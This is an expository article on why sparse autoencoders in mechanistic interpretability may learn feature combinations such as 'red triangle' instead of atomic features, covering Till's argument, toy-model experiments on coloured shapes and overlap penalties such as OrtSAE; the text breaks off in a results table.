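# When sparse autoencoders learn combinations instead of parts: the toy-model evidence

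## Colours, shapes and what a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Two groups brought it to language models in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used it on small models of the Pythia family in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used it on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported training one with 16 million hidden units on the activity of GPT-4.

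Researchers hope that each hidden unit in a sparse autoencoder will represent one of the parts that make up the data. This sometimes fails on small artificial datasets, where the experimenter has chosen the parts and so knows what they are. The experimenter builds the data from parts such as "red" and "triangle", but the autoencoder learns a unit for "red triangle". Since early 2024, researchers have been trying to work out when and why this happens.

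Single neurons are often hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious candidates for the parts of a network. Bricken and colleagues describe one in their small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It helps to look at all the neurons in a layer together. Their activity on a given input is a list of numbers, and so a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature, a property of the input such as a colour, as a direction in this space. If several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

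In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. The features then interfere with one another slightly, but this does little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

### The autoencoder and its loss

Someone who has only the activation vectors must find both the directions and the strengths. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with one hidden layer. Its hidden units are latents, and the number of latents is its width. Bricken and colleagues write the computation in two steps, here with E for the encoder weights, D for the decoder weights, and b and c for learned offsets:

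f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

In the encoding step, each latent takes a weighted sum of the entries of the input x. The ReLU function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the latent's activation, and a latent fires when its activation is positive. The decoding step multiplies each firing latent's direction, a column of D, by its activation and adds the results to give the reconstruction x̂.

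Many papers also call the latents "features". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the two terms because an attempt to recover features has to show that the latents match them. The experimenter also chooses the number of latents, called the width, while the number of features in a real network is unknown. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same layer of 512 neurons.

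Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance between input and reconstruction penalises inaccuracy. The sum of the activations is their L1 norm, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Papers scale these terms differently, so any threshold stated in λ depends on the scaling used. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the penalty over the latents. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) halves the squared error, so a given λ there is equivalent to 2λ in the formula above.

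Finally, every decoder direction must have length 1. Without this rule, training could double the length of every decoder direction and halve every activation, which would halve the L1 penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this would drive the penalty towards zero without setting any latent's activation to zero. Cunningham and colleagues give this as their reason for normalising, and *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a blog post on an early toy experiment, describes such rescaling as "cheating".

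Researchers want to keep the number of latents that fire small. The average of that number over inputs is L0. It is a poor target for gradient descent because a count changes in whole steps and has no slope to follow, so researchers use the L1 norm as a substitute. L1 penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence, so training slightly lowers the activation of every latent that fires. Suppose the decoder directions are perpendicular and the right activation for some latent is a. The loss then contains (z − a)² + λz for that latent, and the z that minimises it is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The proofs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) confirm this. With λ at 0.2, a latent whose activation should be 1 has an activation of 0.9.

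TopK autoencoders don't use the penalty. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the idea for image data, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The loss is the squared error alone. The experimenter can therefore choose L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it, and the remaining activations do not shrink. However, every input gets the same k latents to work with, whether it contains one feature or five. BatchTopK, a variant, applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs.

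### Fifteen coloured shapes

Much of this literature uses an example from *Distributed Representations*, an informal essay by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic (Olah, 2023). Olah considers how a handful of neurons might represent coloured shapes, an illustration he borrowed from a 1989 work by Thorpe on neural coding. The example has five colours (white, red, green, blue and black) and three shapes (circle, triangle and square), which make 8 parts and 15 combinations. A "local" code has one neuron for each combination, while a "compositional" code has one for each part, so a red triangle activates two neurons.

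Olah does not treat the local code as a mistake. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without confusing them with a blue circle and a red square, whereas in the compositional code both pairs activate the same four neurons. A later neuron can also use a weighted sum of the local code to pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, which the compositional code does not allow. But the local code needs more neurons, and it has no unit for "red". A simple classifier could still detect red by adding up the three neurons for red shapes, but Olah warns against concluding from this that the code has a "red" feature.

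The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. With two groups of N values each, there are 2N parts and N² combinations. If every input contains one value from each group and all pairs are equally likely, each part appears in 1/N of the inputs and each combination in 1/N² of them.

| N | Parts | Share of inputs with a given part | Combinations | Share of inputs with a given combination |
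|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/3 | 9 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 10 | 1/5 | 25 | 1/25 |
| 10 | 20 | 1/10 | 100 | 1/100 |

Two colours and two shapes make four parts and four combinations, so an autoencoder with four latents has room for all the parts or all the combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are 20 parts and 100 combinations. Representing every combination then takes five times as many latents as representing every part, and each combination latent has a tenth as many examples to learn from as a latent for a single colour or shape.

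An autoencoder trained on such data can learn either code. A factored solution has one latent per feature. In a conjunction solution, some or all of the latents stand for combinations of features, and each of these conjunction latents fires when its features are present together. To compare the two solutions, suppose the input is a red triangle, with both features present at strength 1, and the directions for "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular and of length 1. The input is then the sum of the two directions, and by Pythagoras its length is √2, or about 1.41.

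The factored solution reconstructs this input with two latents, "red" and "triangle", each with activation 1. The conjunction solution uses a single latent whose direction points halfway between red and triangle. Since that direction too must have length 1, the latent needs an activation of √2 to reach the input. Both reconstructions are exact. The factored one has two latents active and an L1 norm of 2, the conjunction one has a single latent active and an L1 norm of √2, and this gap is where the argument that a sparsity penalty rewards combinations begins. (Under an actual L1 penalty all three activations would come out lower by λ/2.)

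### Data with a known answer

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so we cannot use it to choose between them. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case of the same problem. An infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every input perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, but we would learn nothing from it about the structure of the data.

In a real language model, Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics texts and another for "the" in mathematics. They had expected something more like Olah's compositional code, with "the" and "physics" as separate parts. The L1 penalty may have pushed the autoencoder towards a local code, or the transformer itself may use one, since a dedicated "the in physics" direction would let it make sharper predictions about the next word. They thought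 the transformer was at least partly responsible, but there is no list of a real model's true features to check this against.

Synthetic data provide the list, which is why Elhage and colleagues had already used them in their study of superposition. The experimenter fixes a set of feature directions, draws at random which features are active in each input and how strongly, and adds up the results. The autoencoder receives only the sums. The experimenter can then vary one property at a time, such as how often two features occur in the same input. Olah's coloured shapes are all two-hot inputs, each with one colour and one shape. A dataset may also include one-hot inputs, which contain only a colour or only a shape.

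Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, regard this kind of experiment as a lower bound. Synthetic data are built as sums of feature directions, which is the structure sparse autoencoders were designed for, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on a toy dataset does not show that a method will work on a real model, because the success may be due largely to the dataset itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also complain that many of these experiments use fewer than ten independent features and that every paper builds its own set-up, which makes results hard to compare.

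Scoring relies mainly on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between a latent's decoder direction and a true feature direction. It is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The "red triangle" latent points halfway between its two features, at 45 degrees to each, so its cosine similarity with each is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

An average similarity of 0.71 can look like partial success even when no latent stands for a single part. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with features one to one, choose the pairing with the highest total absolute cosine similarity, and report the mean over the pairs. Suppose there are two colours and two shapes with perpendicular directions, and an autoencoder has learned only the four combinations. Each latent can pair with a different feature at 0.71, so the average is also 0.71.

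Plascencia uses cut-offs instead of an average. An autoencoder recovers the features only if each one has its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, which allows an angle of about 18 degrees. A latent counts as merged if it fires on at least one test input, its direction lies within 0.05 of a weighted sum of two features with both weights at least 0.1, and its cosine with each of the two is no higher than 0.9. The "red triangle" latent meets these conditions easily, with both weights at 0.71. Some latents count as neither a recovery nor a merger. One example is a latent that is mostly red with some triangle mixed in, at a cosine of 0.92 with red. Another is an equal blend of three perpendicular features, because no weighted sum of two comes close enough to it.

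These scores all measure the direction a latent writes, not when it fires, which depends on the encoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also treat each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. If all fifteen coloured shapes are equally common, a "red triangle" latent that fires only on red triangles detects red with perfect precision. But it misses red circles and red squares, so its recall is one third and its F1 score is 0.5.

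## The first argument that a sparsity penalty rewards combinations

The argument goes back to a February 2024 post by Demian Till on the forum LessWrong, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024). Till claimed that the L1 penalty may lead an autoencoder to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. He also thought that some rarer features might then get no latent, not even as part of a combination.

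Till borrowed the phrase "true features" from Bricken and colleagues and defined it loosely. A true feature is a direction in activation space that encodes one reasonably clear quantity. It plays a causal role, so switching it on or off changes the network's output in an understandable way. It is also atomic, meaning that an arbitrary mixture of two true features is not itself a true feature. This last condition rules out the direction for "red triangle," which might well meet the first two because it has a clear meaning and adding it to a network's activity could have sensible effects.

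### Three features, three latents

Till's example is a layer with three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, in roughly fixed proportions. Feature 3 is much rarer. An autoencoder with three latents could give each feature its own latent. It may instead learn one latent for feature 1 without feature 2, one for feature 2 without feature 1, and one for the two together, which leaves none for feature 3.

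Till made this argument in words and diagrams, but four simplifying assumptions let us make it numerically: the three directions are perpendicular, every feature has strength 1 when present, feature 3 occurs alone, and the autoencoder exactly reconstructs whatever it represents. With the loss from the previous section, the two dictionaries compare as follows.

| Input | Loss with one latent per feature | Loss with "1 alone", "2 alone" and "1 and 2" |
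|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | λ | λ |
| Feature 2 alone | λ | λ |
| Features 1 and 2 | 2λ | √2 λ |
| Feature 3 | λ | 1 |

Let q be the share of inputs that contain features 1 and 2 together, and r the share that contain feature 3. The combination latent saves (2 − √2)λ every time features 1 and 2 co-occur, which comes to λ(2 − √2)q on average. Without a latent for feature 3, each of its appearances adds a squared error of 1. But no latent fires on these inputs either, so the autoencoder avoids a penalty of λ, and the net cost is r(1 − λ). Dropping feature 3 therefore lowers the loss when

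r < λ(2 − √2)q / (1 − λ)

With λ at 0.1 and q at 0.2, the right-hand side is about 0.013. If features 1 and 2 occur together in a fifth of the inputs, the autoencoder does better without feature 3 as long as feature 3 appears in fewer than about 1.3% of them. The threshold rises quickly with λ:

| λ | Feature 3 is dropped below this rate, if q = 0.2 | How many times rarer than the pair it must be |
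|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 1.7 |

Exact reconstruction is the least realistic of these assumptions, because the L1 penalty shrinks activations. If every latent takes its best activation instead, the threshold for λ = 0.1 and q = 0.2 falls only slightly, from 0.0130 to 0.0124. At λ = 0.5, it falls from 0.117 to 0.082.

The features do not have to be correlated for this to work. Two independent features that each appear in 45% of the inputs co-occur in about 20% of them, and only the 20% enters the formula. But rare independent features almost never co-occur. If each appears in 1% of the inputs, q is 0.0001, and with λ at 0.1, feature 3 would have to be about 1,500 times rarer than either of them before the autoencoder gained anything by dropping it. The argument is therefore weak for sparse features unless they co-occur much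 more often than by chance.

Features 1 and 2 must also appear separately fairly often. If feature 2 hardly ever occurred without feature 1, "2 alone" would be the least useful latent, and the autoencoder could drop it and keep feature 3.

A smaller λ makes it less likely that feature 3 disappears. But the threshold is above zero for any positive λ, so a rare enough feature always loses its latent to a common enough pair. Till also worried that a weak penalty does little to stop the autoencoder from representing features by arbitrary directions spread over many latents, and he doubted that any value of λ would avoid both problems.

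### Weights that keep the latents apart

The combination latent lowers the sparsity penalty only if the other two latents are inactive when it fires. Till noted that the encoder would need negative weights and thresholds for this but did not give their values, and a commenter on the post asked for them. An input with feature 1 alone points partly in the direction of "1 and 2", so without a suitable bias the combination latent would fire on it and spoil the reconstruction.

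Another commenter answered with a few lines of code. If a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of features 1 and 2 in the input, the three latents compute

"1 alone" = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

"2 alone" = ReLU(a₂ − a₁)

"1 and 2" = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

When only feature 1 is present, the three sums are 1, −1 and 0, so only the first latent fires. When only feature 2 is present, only the second does. When both are present at strength 1, the first two sums are 0 and the third is 1. Each kind of input therefore activates exactly one latent. (Multiplying the third latent's weights and bias by √2 gives it the activation of √2 that it needs to reconstruct the pair.)

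So a single layer with a ReLU can produce the behaviour that Till described, at least for features that are either absent or present at strength 1. The construction can fail at other strengths. If feature 1 appears alone at strength 2, the combination latent fires even though feature 2 is absent. If both features appear at strength 0.5, all three sums are zero and the autoencoder reconstructs nothing.

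Different weights could fix the second of these failures but not the first. To fire on the two features together but not on either alone, a latent must have a positive weight on each and a negative bias. Any single feature that is strong enough will then activate it. In data where strengths vary a lot, a clean "1 and 2" latent is therefore harder to build than the example suggests.

Till's solution would also score too well on a metric based only on decoder directions. The latents for "1 alone" and "2 alone" have exactly the same directions as features 1 and 2, so each has a cosine similarity of 1 with a true feature. But the "1 alone" latent doesn't activate when feature 2 is present. If feature 1 occurs by itself in 10% of the inputs and with feature 2 in another 20%, this latent detects feature 1 in only a third of the inputs that contain it.

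### Why more latents might not help

Making the autoencoder wider may not solve the problem. In the example, a fourth latent could represent feature 3, and Till accepted that this would presumably be enough if features 1 and 2 always occurred in the same proportions. But if the proportions vary, the autoencoder may use the fourth latent for a second mixture, such as a lot of feature 1 with a little of feature 2. A real network has many groups of features that co-occur at many different relative strengths, so Till expected the number of mixtures worth learning to be huge. Even in an autoencoder wide enough to include every rare feature, the true features would be hard to find among combinations with only slightly different meanings.

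A latent for the second mixture saves much less than a latent for the first. If an input has feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.5, two single-feature latents reconstruct it with activations that add up to 1.5. The three latents above already reconstruct it exactly with a total of 1.21, because "1 alone" fires at 0.5 and "1 and 2" at 0.71. A new latent for this mixture would lower the total to 1.12. That would save 0.09λ on each such input, whereas the first combination latent saved 0.59λ on each input with both features at full strength. With λ at 0.1 and the uneven mixture in a fifth of the inputs, the new latent would be a better use of the space than a latent for feature 3 only if feature 3 appeared in fewer than about 0.2% of the inputs. Till's reply to the width objection therefore holds for very rare features, and becomes weaker with each mixture that the autoencoder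 has already covered.

One commenter considered the limiting case that Gao and colleagues later described for k = 1, an autoencoder so wide that every input can have its own latent. Sparsity is then perfect by both the L0 and L1 norms. Because decoder directions have length 1, the activations in an exact reconstruction must add up to at least the length of the input, and a single latent pointing in the input's direction reaches that minimum. The L1 penalty for five perpendicular features of strength 1 is 5λ if each has its own latent, but only 2.24λ if one latent represents all five.

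Till was not sure that perfect sparsity was possible, even in the limit. He suspected that a latent would also fire on inputs in nearby directions, unless all inputs had the same length. For example, the uneven mixture lies exactly halfway between feature 1 alone and the two features at full strength, so before the ReLU, any latent's value on the mixture is the average of its values on those two inputs. If the latent fires on the mixture, it must also fire on at least one of the others. Inputs of equal length don't have this problem because they lie on a sphere, where no point is halfway between two others and a suitable threshold can separate any one input from the rest.

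The commenter did not see the limiting case as a reason to abandon the method. Complete splitting would take exponentially many latents, so practical autoencoders are far from it, and too much splitting may be better than too little. Researchers can still trace how a network computes something when a feature is split across several latents, whereas a latent that mixes unrelated features is harder to work with. Till mostly agreed, but he pointed out that the autoencoder may make room for its combinations by leaving out rare features altogether, and researchers could not reconstruct those features from the remaining latents.

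### "The" in mathematical prose

Till thought that this had already happened in a language model. Bricken and colleagues had found that latents become more numerous and more specific as the autoencoder gets wider, which they called feature splitting. At a width of 512 they found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. At 4,096 they found three, and at 16,384 many more. Their latent for "the" in mathematical prose also split, and in the widest of the three autoencoders one latent responded to "the" in complex analysis and another to "the" in topology and abstract algebra.

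They conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited width would learn an ideal set of very specific features. The transformer would store similar features in nearly the same direction, and a narrow autoencoder would learn only a coarse summary of each group of similar features. On this view, a wider autoencoder gives a more accurate account of the transformer's features.

Till suggested the reverse. Perhaps the transformer has one feature for the word "the", another for mathematical prose and another for physics writing, with directions that are close to perpendicular. An autoencoder that finds "the" in mathematical prose has then learned a combination, just as it might learn "red triangle". A narrow autoencoder would learn the most common combinations, such as "the" with mathematics, which is more common than "the" with topology. A wider one has room for the combination of "the", mathematics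 and topology. It might have no latent for "the" alone, because the combinations would cover nearly every context in which the word appears.

Both accounts predict that related latents will point in similar directions. Bricken and colleagues' explanation is that the transformer itself packs similar features close together, while Till's is that the latents combine some of the same features. If those features are perpendicular and equally strong, a latent for "the" with mathematics and one for "the" with physics have a cosine similarity of 1/2. Latents for "the" with mathematics and topology and "the" with mathematics and algebra share two of their three features, so their cosine similarity is 2/3.

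A commenter found that the latents of an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small were much closer to one another than random directions would be. This held for each latent's nearest, tenth-nearest and hundredth-nearest neighbours. The finding supports the prediction but doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct.

The latents' effects on the transformer's output do not rule out combinations either. Bricken and colleagues reported that the latent for "the" in machine learning makes words such as "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to come next, while the one for abstract algebra and topology does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". They took this as a sign that the finer distinctions are real. But a feature that promotes nouns, added to one that promotes the vocabulary of algebra, could have a similar effect.

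Till also pointed out that splitting appeared throughout their results even though they had tried a range of penalties, and he inferred that no value of λ was likely to prevent combinations. This evidence supports his inference only if the split latents are combinations, which is disputed.

He suggested a more direct test. If "the" in mathematical prose is a combination, its direction should be roughly a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose. Leask and Bussmann (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, did something similar by training sparse autoencoders, called "meta-SAEs", on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. They concluded that the original latents are not atomic. This favours Till's account, although even if we can split a latent into meaningful parts, the language model may not build it from those parts.

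### Penalising overlap

Till's remedy was to add a third term to the loss, so that the loss rises when latents point in similar directions. The term is the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of latent directions. The "1 and 2" latent has a similarity of 0.71 with each of its two neighbours, for a total of 1.41. With three latents for three perpendicular features, the total is zero. In the example with λ at 0.1 and q at 0.2, the combination lowers the loss by less than 0.012, so a weight of only about 0.0083 on the new term would be enough to outweigh that reduction.

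One commenter objected that the term would miss such latents, because the encoder weights for "1 and 2" are perpendicular to those for "1 alone" and "2 alone". Till answered that he meant the decoder directions, which do overlap.

The proposal relies on the true features being close to perpendicular. If two of them naturally point in similar directions, a strong penalty will push the autoencoder away from the right answer, as Till acknowledged. He proposed training autoencoders on the same network with and without the penalty. If the penalty made reconstruction much worse, that would be evidence against the assumption. A commenter ran a quick test with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model, using a variant of the penalty. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and the number of latents active per input went from about 17 to 18. This suggests that the penalty does little harm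 to reconstruction, but the test did not measure whether the new latents were any closer to the true features.

Computation was another concern, because an autoencoder with 100,000 latents has about five billion pairs to compare. Commenters discussed shortcuts such as checking each latent only against its closest neighbours. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) returns to the idea, adding a penalty on the squared overlaps between decoder directions to a TopK autoencoder. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, published three weeks after Till's post, includes an early test on synthetic data.

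Till's argument was about which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training does not always find that dictionary, and the post contained no experiment. The first evidence from training came in the comments, from a reader working on the same problem who had built some toy models with perpendicular features. The reader posted a heatmap of the cosine similarities between the learned and true directions, in which no latent matched any individual feature. Till had predicted a less complete failure, with two of the three latents still writing the direction of a single feature. The reader called the result a minimal proof of concept, which could not show that the same thing happens in larger models, and added a larger example. Till found the results hard to understand and asked for a more detailed write-up.

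## Two colours and two shapes: the first dedicated experiment

In March 2024, Anders, Neo and colleagues tested Till's argument by training autoencoders on data with known parts. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, they reduced Olah's coloured shapes to two colours and two shapes. Most of their autoencoders learned combinations. Neither a wide search over training settings nor the penalty Till had proposed prevented this. Commenters soon asked whether such data had any true parts to find, but the later experiments start from this one.

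### Four features in a plane

Every input contains one of two colours and one of two shapes, which we can call red, green, triangle and circle. The four pairs are equally likely, so each feature appears in half the inputs, and an input's colour is independent of its shape. The strength of a feature is a random number between 0 and 1. In one version of the data, the colour and shape in an input have the same strength, and in the other, their strengths are independent.

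The autoencoder never receives these four numbers directly. Anders and colleagues first trained a small network to squeeze them into two numbers and then restore them, using a design from Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the four strengths, h is the pair of hidden values and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. The autoencoder trains on h. Because h has only two values, it is a point in a plane, and the experimenters could draw the direction of every feature and every latent as an arrow.

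The trained network stored red and green in opposite directions along one line, and triangle and circle in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. An input with red at strength a and triangle at strength b therefore has hidden values (a, b). To reconstruct the input, the network computes how far this point lies along each feature's direction, which gives a for red, −a for green, b for triangle and −b for circle. The ReLU replaces the two negative numbers with zero, which recovers the input exactly.

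Anders and colleagues were surprised to see four features share two dimensions, because earlier toy networks had used superposition only for rare features, and each of these appears in half of the inputs. But red and green never occur together, so they cannot interfere with each other, no matter how common they are.

In the same arrangement, when colour and shape are equally strong, a red triangle points along the diagonal between red and triangle, and a red circle points along the diagonal between red and circle. The four features form an upright cross, and the four combinations form the same cross turned by 45 degrees. An autoencoder with four latents can learn either cross.

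### Training the autoencoders

The autoencoder has the usual form, but its loss differs slightly from the one given earlier. Anders and colleagues divided the squared error on each input by the squared length of that input, so that a reconstruction of zero always scores 1. As a result, when a single latent reconstructs an input of length a, its best activation is a − λa²/2 instead of a − λ/2. With λ at 0.3, an activation that should be 1 falls to 0.85, while one that should be 0.1 falls only to 0.0985. Under the ordinary loss, the same λ would have reduced the weaker activation to zero.

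They tried five values of λ (0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1) and five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003, and trained five autoencoders from different random starts at each setting, for a total of 125 for each dataset in the sweep. Each autoencoder trained on 128 million samples in batches of 1,024. That is a lot of training for a model that only has to learn four directions in a plane, so short training is unlikely to explain the failures.

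### When colour and shape are equally strong

In the first version of the data, every input lies exactly on one of the four diagonals. With λ at 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.0003, all five autoencoders learned directions away from the true features, and only one found any true feature.

The loss favours this outcome because, as in the earlier red-triangle example, one latent fires in place of two and the L1 norm is 29% lower. If the network stores each feature with length 1 and every latent takes its best activation, the average losses at λ = 0.3 are 0.27 for the factored solution and 0.20 for the conjunction solution. At λ = 1 they are 0.67 and 0.54. The conjunction solution has the lower loss at all five values of λ in the sweep.

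It is also much easier to build here than in Till's example, where the encoder needed negative weights and a carefully chosen bias to keep the latents apart. In this plane, red triangles are perpendicular to red circles and opposite to green circles. A "red triangle" latent with encoder weights along its own diagonal and a bias of zero therefore fires only on red triangles. This works at any feature strength, whereas the latent in Till's example could fire on a single strong feature.

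For each setting in the sweep, Anders and colleagues plotted the autoencoder with the lowest loss and the one whose latents responded most selectively to single features. They measured selectivity with a score that Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger introduced in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022). The score is a latent's largest activation divided by the sum of its activations when each feature is presented alone at strength 1. A latent that fires only for red scores 1. The "red triangle" latent above responds equally to red and triangle, so it scores 0.5.

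Only one of the 25 settings, with a low λ and a moderate learning rate, produced an autoencoder that mostly matched the true features, and the match was imperfect. Anders and colleagues thought this made some sense, since a large λ should push the autoencoder towards combinations, but they also suspected that this λ was too low to enforce any sparsity.

Till pointed out a second kind of failure in the sweep in a comment under the post. The best solution for these data has its decoder directions exactly on the diagonals, whatever the value of λ, and very few of the autoencoders came close to it. Till had argued that the training objective differs from what researchers want, but in this experiment training also often failed to reach the optimum of that objective. Till wondered whether models with so few parameters get stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change can improve. Anders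 could not explain the result either, but reported that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often in preliminary runs.

### When the strengths are independent

When colour and shape varied separately, almost all the autoencoders learned the four diagonals, more cleanly than before and across the whole range of settings. Anders and colleagues called this strange. One might expect the autoencoders to be less likely to learn these combinations, because the inputs no longer fall on four lines.

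The L1 penalty still slightly favours the diagonals. For a red triangle with strengths a and b, the factored solution has activations a and b, which sum to 1 on average. In the conjunction solution, the "red triangle" latent activates at (a + b)/√2. This overshoots the weaker feature, so a second latent corrects it by activating at |a − b|/√2. The two activations sum to √2 times the larger strength, or 0.94 on average. With exact reconstruction, the conjunction solution therefore reduces the penalty by about 6%, compared with 29% when the strengths were equal. The size of this reduction is evidently a poor guide to how reliably training will find the combinations.

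The conjunction solution does not use fewer latents in this case either. Both solutions need two for almost every input, so they have the same L0, but they differ in their L1 norm. If the experimenters could have penalised the number of active latents directly, they would have had no reason to expect one solution over the other.

The learned latents are not really detectors of combinations here, either. With no bias, the "red triangle" latent also fires on the half of red circles where red is the stronger feature, because those points still lie partly along the red-triangle diagonal. It likewise fires on half of the green triangles. Its decoder direction is still that of a combination, so a plot of decoder directions can't distinguish it from the cleaner latent in the equal-strength data.

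Some autoencoders found the true features at high learning rates and low λ, but other random starts at the same settings reached a lower loss by learning combinations, as the calculation predicts. Jermyn and colleagues had seen a related effect in a different toy network, which had to recover 512 features from 64 dimensions. A higher learning rate gave them many more neurons that responded to a single feature, at the same loss, so training settings could select the more interpretable of two equally good solutions. In the coloured-shape data, the true features give a slightly higher loss than the combinations, so choosing the run with the lowest loss discards them.

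### Showing the autoencoder single features

In both datasets, no input ever contains a colour without a shape. Anders and colleagues acknowledged that combinations might then be the natural description of the data, and added one-hot inputs. They tried making these half of the data and three quarters of it, and showed results for the second case. Its probabilities are:

| | Triangle | Circle | No shape |
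|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Green | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| No colour | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

Red now appears in 31% of the inputs, and in three fifths of those it appears alone. The strengths of the two features in a pair are independent.

This helped, but not reliably. None of the lowest-loss autoencoders had found the true features when trained only on two-hot inputs, and now some did. Others still learned combinations, and the successes followed no robust trend in the learning rate or λ. The post concluded that the L1 penalty can lead to combinations even when the autoencoder receives the true features 75% of the time.

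But the penalty is a poor explanation for these failures. The conjunction solution has no latent for red alone, so it must reconstruct red from "red triangle" and "red circle", whose shape components cancel because triangle and circle are opposites. For a feature of strength a, this takes two latents with a total activation of √2 a, whereas the factored solution needs one latent with an activation of a. The following table shows the average L1 norm of each solution, assuming exact reconstruction and independent strengths.

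| Share of one-hot inputs | Factored solution | Conjunction solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The two solutions have the same L1 penalty when about 22% of the inputs are one-hot. Above that share, the true features have the lower penalty. At 75% the difference is large, so an autoencoder that learns the combinations has failed to find the best solution available. These failures look more like the optimisation problem Till noticed than the problem he originally described.

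Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate the same drawback with an invented word. Suppose someone sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins "sidewalktree" to save space. To describe a tree on its own, they then have to combine it with a second word, such as "nosidewalk". They would have done better with "tree" and "sidewalk". The invented word is worthwhile only if trees and sidewalks rarely occur apart.

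### Two penalties on overlap

Till had suggested penalising latents that point in similar directions. Anders and colleagues tried two versions of this. The first added the average cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions to the loss, and the second added the average absolute similarity. Neither helped the autoencoders find the true features.

The first version gives both solutions the same value. Each is a cross of four arrows, and one is the other turned by 45 degrees, which leaves the angles between the arrows unchanged. For four arrows of length 1, the sum of the six pairwise cosines is at least −2, and both crosses reach that minimum. The autoencoders therefore found the same combinations as before.

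With absolute values, some autoencoders again found the combinations, while in others two of the latents collapsed onto the same direction. In the post's example, two arrows coincide and the other two are perpendicular to them. One of the coinciding arrows has absolute similarities of 1, 0 and 0 with the rest, for a total of 1. To reach the empty fourth arm of the cross, it would have to pass through a position at 45, 45 and 135 degrees to the others, where the total is about 2.12. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so the arrow stays where it is. Reaching the fourth arm wouldn't reduce the penalty either, because opposite arrows also have an absolute similarity of 1, so the total would again be 1.

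These failures depend heavily on having only two dimensions. Till's proposal assumed that the true features are nearly perpendicular, but here red and green are opposites, which the absolute version treats as complete overlap. If the four features were perpendicular, "red triangle" and "red circle" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share red. The absolute similarities would add up to 2 for the four combinations and to zero for the four features, so the penalty would favour the features. Anders and colleagues warned that a penalty that fails in this small case might still work in other models.

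A later version of the idea did have an effect on language models. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) take each latent's largest cosine similarity with any other latent, square it, and add the average over all latents to the loss. To avoid comparing billions of pairs, they randomly divide the latents into groups of 8,192 at every training step and compare only within each group, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of latents instead of its square.

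They tested this on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, by adding the penalty to a BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of 70 active latents. The composition rate is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can explain, so a lower value suggests that latents are harder to break into shared parts. The absorption rate measures how often a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one already includes its direction. The figures are for layer 20 of each model.

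| Model and autoencoder | Variance explained | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
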